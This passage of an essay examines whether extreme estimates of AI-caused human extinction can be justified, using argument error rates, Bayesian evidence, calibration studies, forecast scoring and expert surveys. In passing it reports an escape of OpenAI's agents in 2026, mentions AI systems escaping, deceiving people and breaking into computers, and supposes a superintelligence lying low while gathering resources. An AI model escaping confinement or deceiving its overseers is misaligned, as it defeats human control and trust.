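Suppose extinction is certain if the impossibility argument is sound and 20 percent likely if it isn't. (Twenty percent is the top of Hinton's range.) A person who is 95 percent sure the argument is sound then arrives at 1 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 96 percent. To reach 99 percent, she has to be 98.75 percent sure. To reach 99.999999 percent, she has to put the chance that the argument is unsound at no more than about one in 80 million.

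These limits depend on how likely extinction would be without the argument:

| Extinction if the argument is wrong | Largest chance of error compatible with 99% | Largest chance of error compatible with 99.999999% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% | 1 in 95 million |
| 20% | 1.25% | 1 in 80 million |
| 50% | 2% | 1 in 50 million |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| 95% | 20% | 1 in 5 million |

Someone who would put extinction at 95 percent even without the impossibility argument, which is roughly Yudkowsky's position, needs to be only 80 percent sure of the argument to reach 99 percent. But most of her confidence would come from her other reasons, and even she would have to be almost infallible to reach 99.999999 percent.

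Ord and colleagues examine how often arguments that look sound turn out to be wrong, starting with retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model gave an estimate of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of flawed papers must be higher. Calculation errors are even more common. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

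Mathematical proofs are more reliable than biomedical papers, as Yampolskiy's defenders could point out, but mathematicians make mistakes too. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the gap in it. After years of work on Thomas Hales's very long proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Rice's theorem deserves far more confidence than that, because its proof is short and generations of students have checked it.

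The theorem is only part of the argument. Ord and colleagues distinguish three things that have to be right: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations. In Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, the model was wrong. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. In Yampolskiy's argument, computability theory is the background theory and the proofs take the place of calculations. Both are mostly sound. Most of the doubt is about the model, which is the claim that a superintelligence nobody can fully verify will sooner or later kill everyone.

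Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. A 1999 safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, used about 30 steps to put the risk that the machine would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3 percent, far more than the estimated risk. The analysis did turn out to have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Yampolskiy's argument has about seven steps, so keeping its total chance of error down to one in 80 million would require a chance of only about one in 560 million at each step.

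A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure of Yampolskiy's argument and 95 percent sure of Landry and Ellen's. If the two were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 0.25 percent, and with the same 20 percent fallback her probability of extinction would be 99.8 percent. This is the most promising way to get above 99 percent. But both arguments assume that imperfect control must eventually fail in a way that kills everyone, and both fail if that assumption is wrong. To reach 99.999999 percent, she would need seven independent arguments in total, each as convincing as these two.

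### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how strong the evidence has to be. A person should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19. To get to 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1, she needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × 19, or 1,881. To get to 99.999999 percent, she needs a ratio of about 1.9 billion.

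Suppose an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was certain to happen if AI is going to kill everyone, and had a 50 percent chance of happening if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the incident should raise a 5 percent estimate of the probability of extinction to about 9.5 percent. It would take 11 independent pieces of evidence of this strength to get from 5 percent to 99 percent, and 31 to get to 99.999999 percent.

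A theorem such as Rice's is true whether or not humanity survives, so learning about it should raise a person's p(doom) only if it rules out some of the ways she thought we might survive. It would do so if she had been counting on a universal safety checker, for example. But to raise her p(doom) from 5 percent to 99 percent, the theorem would have to rule out futures that made up all but 1/1,881 of the probability she had given to survival.

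The chance of being fooled also limits how much a convincing argument can raise her estimate. Suppose that even if humanity is going to survive, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody would come up with an argument for doom that convinces her. Her being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100, which is enough to raise her estimate from 5 percent to 84 percent. For the argument alone to raise it above 99 percent, that 1 percent chance would have to be less than 1 in 1,881.

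### How often people are right when they are nearly sure

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they are virtually certain. They asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and had them estimate the probability that each answer was right. When people said they were 100 percent sure, they were right only about 70 to 85 percent of the time, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

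Because people may say "100 percent" loosely, the researchers ran another experiment using odds, which have no upper limit. Participants judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. They were fairly well calibrated up to about 3 to 1. But when they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time, and when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right about 85 to 90 percent of the time. A lecture on odds and probability didn't eliminate this overconfidence. In a later version, the researchers offered bets on the answers that participants had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen of the 19 participants agreed to bet, although they were wrong on 12 percent of those questions.

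These were quiz questions, and someone who has worked on AI safety for more than a decade might do better in her own field. But experts can be badly overconfident too. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting, about 15 percent of the events experts called impossible happened, and about 25 percent of those they called certain didn't.

According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly find out whether they were right. People tend to be most overconfident about the hardest questions and can even be underconfident about easy ones. Whether humans will go extinct is about as hard to forecast as anything, and nobody gets feedback on their forecasts of it.

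A person needs a long record of correct statements to show that she can be trusted when she claims 99 percent confidence. Someone who is wrong 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting 299 statements in a row right. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, she therefore needs about 300 straight successes to show that her error rate is below 1 percent, and about 300 million to show that it is below one in 100 million. In his essay *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky imagines a person who makes one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At that rate, 300 million statements would take about 285 years. The statements would also have to be independent and about as difficult as predicting what a superintelligence will do.

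This shows that a track record can't justify 99.999999 percent confidence in a claim, so the argument has to justify it alone. The claim could still be true. Yudkowsky leaves the calibration experiments out of his essay because he has seen people use them to dismiss anyone whose opinion they dislike, but forget them when considering their own opinions. The results apply just as much to people who are certain that AI is harmless.

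### Scoring predictions that come due earlier

Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie each one to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory" if the prediction is the death of all humans. Waiting would also bias the results, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived so far. The people who always put the risk at zero will therefore look like the best forecasters.

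Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions can't be tested. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Pessimists could partly answer this objection by publishing predictions about smaller events that would happen sooner.

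The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has started to collect forecasts of this kind. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several advanced language models estimate the chances of various disasters. According to Harford, these disasters range from ones that kill a thousand people to ones that kill 10 percent of the world's population. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models update their forecasts every week and also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. People will be able to check the forecasts about smaller disasters, which may indicate how reliable the others are.

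The logarithmic rule is a suitable way to score such predictions. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is 0 at best and otherwise negative. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating exactly what she believes, and misplaced certainty lowers her score severely. Suppose Ann gives 99.999999 percent to each of a series of events, and Ben gives 90 percent to each. When an event happens, Ann loses almost nothing and Ben loses 0.105. When one doesn't happen, Ann loses 18.4 and Ben loses 2.3, and Ann then needs about 153 correct predictions to catch up with Ben. The Brier score is much more forgiving, since Ann would lose 1 point for the same mistake and Ben 0.81.

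The difference between two people's logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it measures how strongly the results favour one person's view over the other's. If a pessimist gives 90 percent to each of a series of independent events and a sceptic gives 50 percent, every event that happens favours the pessimist by a factor of 1.8. If these were the only two views, thirteen such events in a row would raise credence in the pessimist's view from 5 percent to 99 percent, and 37 would raise it to 99.999999 percent.

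A third person might expect AI systems to escape, deceive people and break into computers just as often as the pessimist does, but also expect humanity to survive. Her predictions would have been just as accurate. Yampolskiy's prediction that AI would escape confinement was a good one, but it doesn't favor his view over hers. A better test would use his premise that the damage from AI failures grows with capability, for instance by predicting that AI will cause an accident that kills a thousand people by one date and a million by another. If these accidents didn't happen, he could still explain why, since he thinks a superintelligence might lie low while it gathers resources. That may be true, but if his view can explain both the accidents and their absence, neither result supports it.

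Pessimists would also have to publish all their predictions in advance and count the misses. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but Babson built a reputation by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true.

### Surveys and tournaments

Someone who can't judge the arguments herself might defer to people who have thought about them, but she won't get a figure close to 99 percent that way. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a very similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before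 the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent. We can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference of opinion, because the audience had chosen to come, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years in the meantime.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys overrepresent some kinds of researcher and that different framings of a question produce substantially different answers. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Critics of the survey also doubt that people who build AI know much about extinction. The survey's lead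 defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* as more robust than people realise, but even if the method is sound, it doesn't make the respondents experts on extinction.

Tournaments use forecasters with better credentials and usually produce lower estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament saw about a 3 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity by the end of the century. That was the median among the AI experts who took part in 2022. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, was 0.38 percent.

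Newer expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. In its spring 2026 survey, the institute defined such a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article. Extinction by the same dates can't be more likely, since it would kill everyone. The language models on the institute's dashboard produce similar forecasts, which Harford reports as less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050 for AI killing roughly a billion people.

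*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher numbers. In this study, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But according to IDM, a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy could each count as a catastrophe. The experts could therefore expect several catastrophes without expecting human extinction.

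*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. The 10% figure is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people have written about it.

A good reason not to defer completely to the low figures is that the forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. It happened in July 2025. Any forecasters who thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction because they expected it to develop slowly should now raise their estimates.

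It is harder to say how much to raise the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent. Multiplying the odds it implies by ten gives 3.7 percent, and multiplying them by a hundred gives about 28 percent. Reaching 99 percent requires multiplying them by about 26,000. A forecaster can be wrong about the speed of AI and still be right that people will survive it, so that mistake alone can't justify such a large correction, though it does make 0.38 percent a poor figure to rely on.

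### Where extreme confidence is ordinary

Confidence above 99 percent is sometimes justified. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that we couldn't run lotteries if we were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. People are also right to be extremely confident that the sun will rise tomorrow and that the next perpetual motion machine won't work, because the principles behind these predictions have passed an enormous number of tests in very similar cases.

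In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky thinks that 99.99 percent confidence might be reasonable for "2 + 2 = 4", which is extremely simple, agrees with everyday experience and is taken for granted by nearly everyone. He doubts that anybody could reach the same level for statements like "53 is a prime number", because he thinks that a person who made 10,000 independent statements of that kind, each about a different subject, would get more than one wrong. This seems too cautious for 53 itself, since it is enough to check that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and anyone can repeat the check in a few seconds. But he is right that confidence should fall quickly as an argument gets longer and harder to check, and an argument about the fate of humanity is far longer than a proof that 53 is prime.

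He also warns that "a degree of uncertainty is not the same as a degree of truth". Perhaps nothing has ever travelled faster than light, but that doesn't entitle anybody to be infinitely sure of it. The same distinction applies to impossibility results. If controlling a superintelligence is impossible, then it is impossible every time, but a person can still be only 90 percent sure that it is impossible. It is easy to confuse an absolute claim with absolute confidence when a speaker expresses an impossibility as a string of nines, as Yampolskiy told Hagens he had done.

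Physicists are sure of the conservation of energy after testing it for more than 150 years in conditions where a violation would have shown up. Yampolskiy could reply that he is just as sure that a superintelligence can't stay under control, but nobody has tested his claim, because no superintelligence has existed. His evidence comes from weaker systems and from theorems about programs in general, so he has to assume that it carries over to a superintelligence. Extreme confidence would be reasonable only if that assumption were itself almost certain.

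### The same test for very low figures

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is usually listed as putting the probability of extinction below 0.01 percent. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Suppose AI poses no risk of extinction if he is right and a 5 percent risk if he is wrong. His estimate is then reasonable only if the chance that he is wrong is below one in 500. If the risk would be 20 percent, that chance has to be below one in 2,000. Those are high standards for an argument about machines that don't exist yet, and Yampolskiy's argument fails to meet the same kind of standard.

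In Bayesian terms, lowering the probability of extinction from 5 percent to 0.01 percent requires evidence that is about 526 times as likely if humanity is safe as if it isn't. Raising it from 5 percent to 99 percent requires evidence that favours extinction by a factor of 1,881, and reaching 99.999999 percent requires a factor of 1.9 billion. So 0.01 percent is a less extreme claim than Yampolskiy's headline figure, at least for someone who starts at 5 percent, but it still needs strong evidence. Harmless behaviour by today's systems is only weak evidence, since even most pessimists expect weak systems to do little damage.

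Physicists have made much bolder claims about safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities of less than 10^−40. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty about its assumptions is much greater than the predicted risk. The chance that a physicist has overlooked something is certainly more than one in 10^40.

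Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings makes a better case, using three arguments. The first is that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second is that those that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. The third is that even if both of these arguments failed, the long lives of certain stars would rule out black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly. Mangano and Giddings concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a number. Ord and colleagues regard the combination as much stronger than any one of the arguments.

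Optimists about AI could try to build a case in the same way. The strong optimist in *AI Survival Stories* gives each of four ways humanity could survive a 90 percent chance of working, which leaves a 0.01 percent chance of extinction. But the multiple-stage objection applies here too, because the same mistake could make several of the four fail. If AI turns out to be much easier to build than people expected, for example, it will be harder to ban, and there will be less time to learn how to detect dangerous systems.

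Low probabilities are easier to defend when the event is specific and the deadline is close. Almost everyone, including Yampolskiy, could reasonably put the chance that AI kills every human before the end of next week below 0.01 percent, because too many things would have to happen first. High probabilities are easier to defend for broad events with no deadline, such as some AI system eventually doing something its designers didn't intend. Extinction this century falls between these cases. Putting its probability below 0.01 percent or above 99.99 percent requires the kind of argument that is right at least several hundred times for every time it is wrong.
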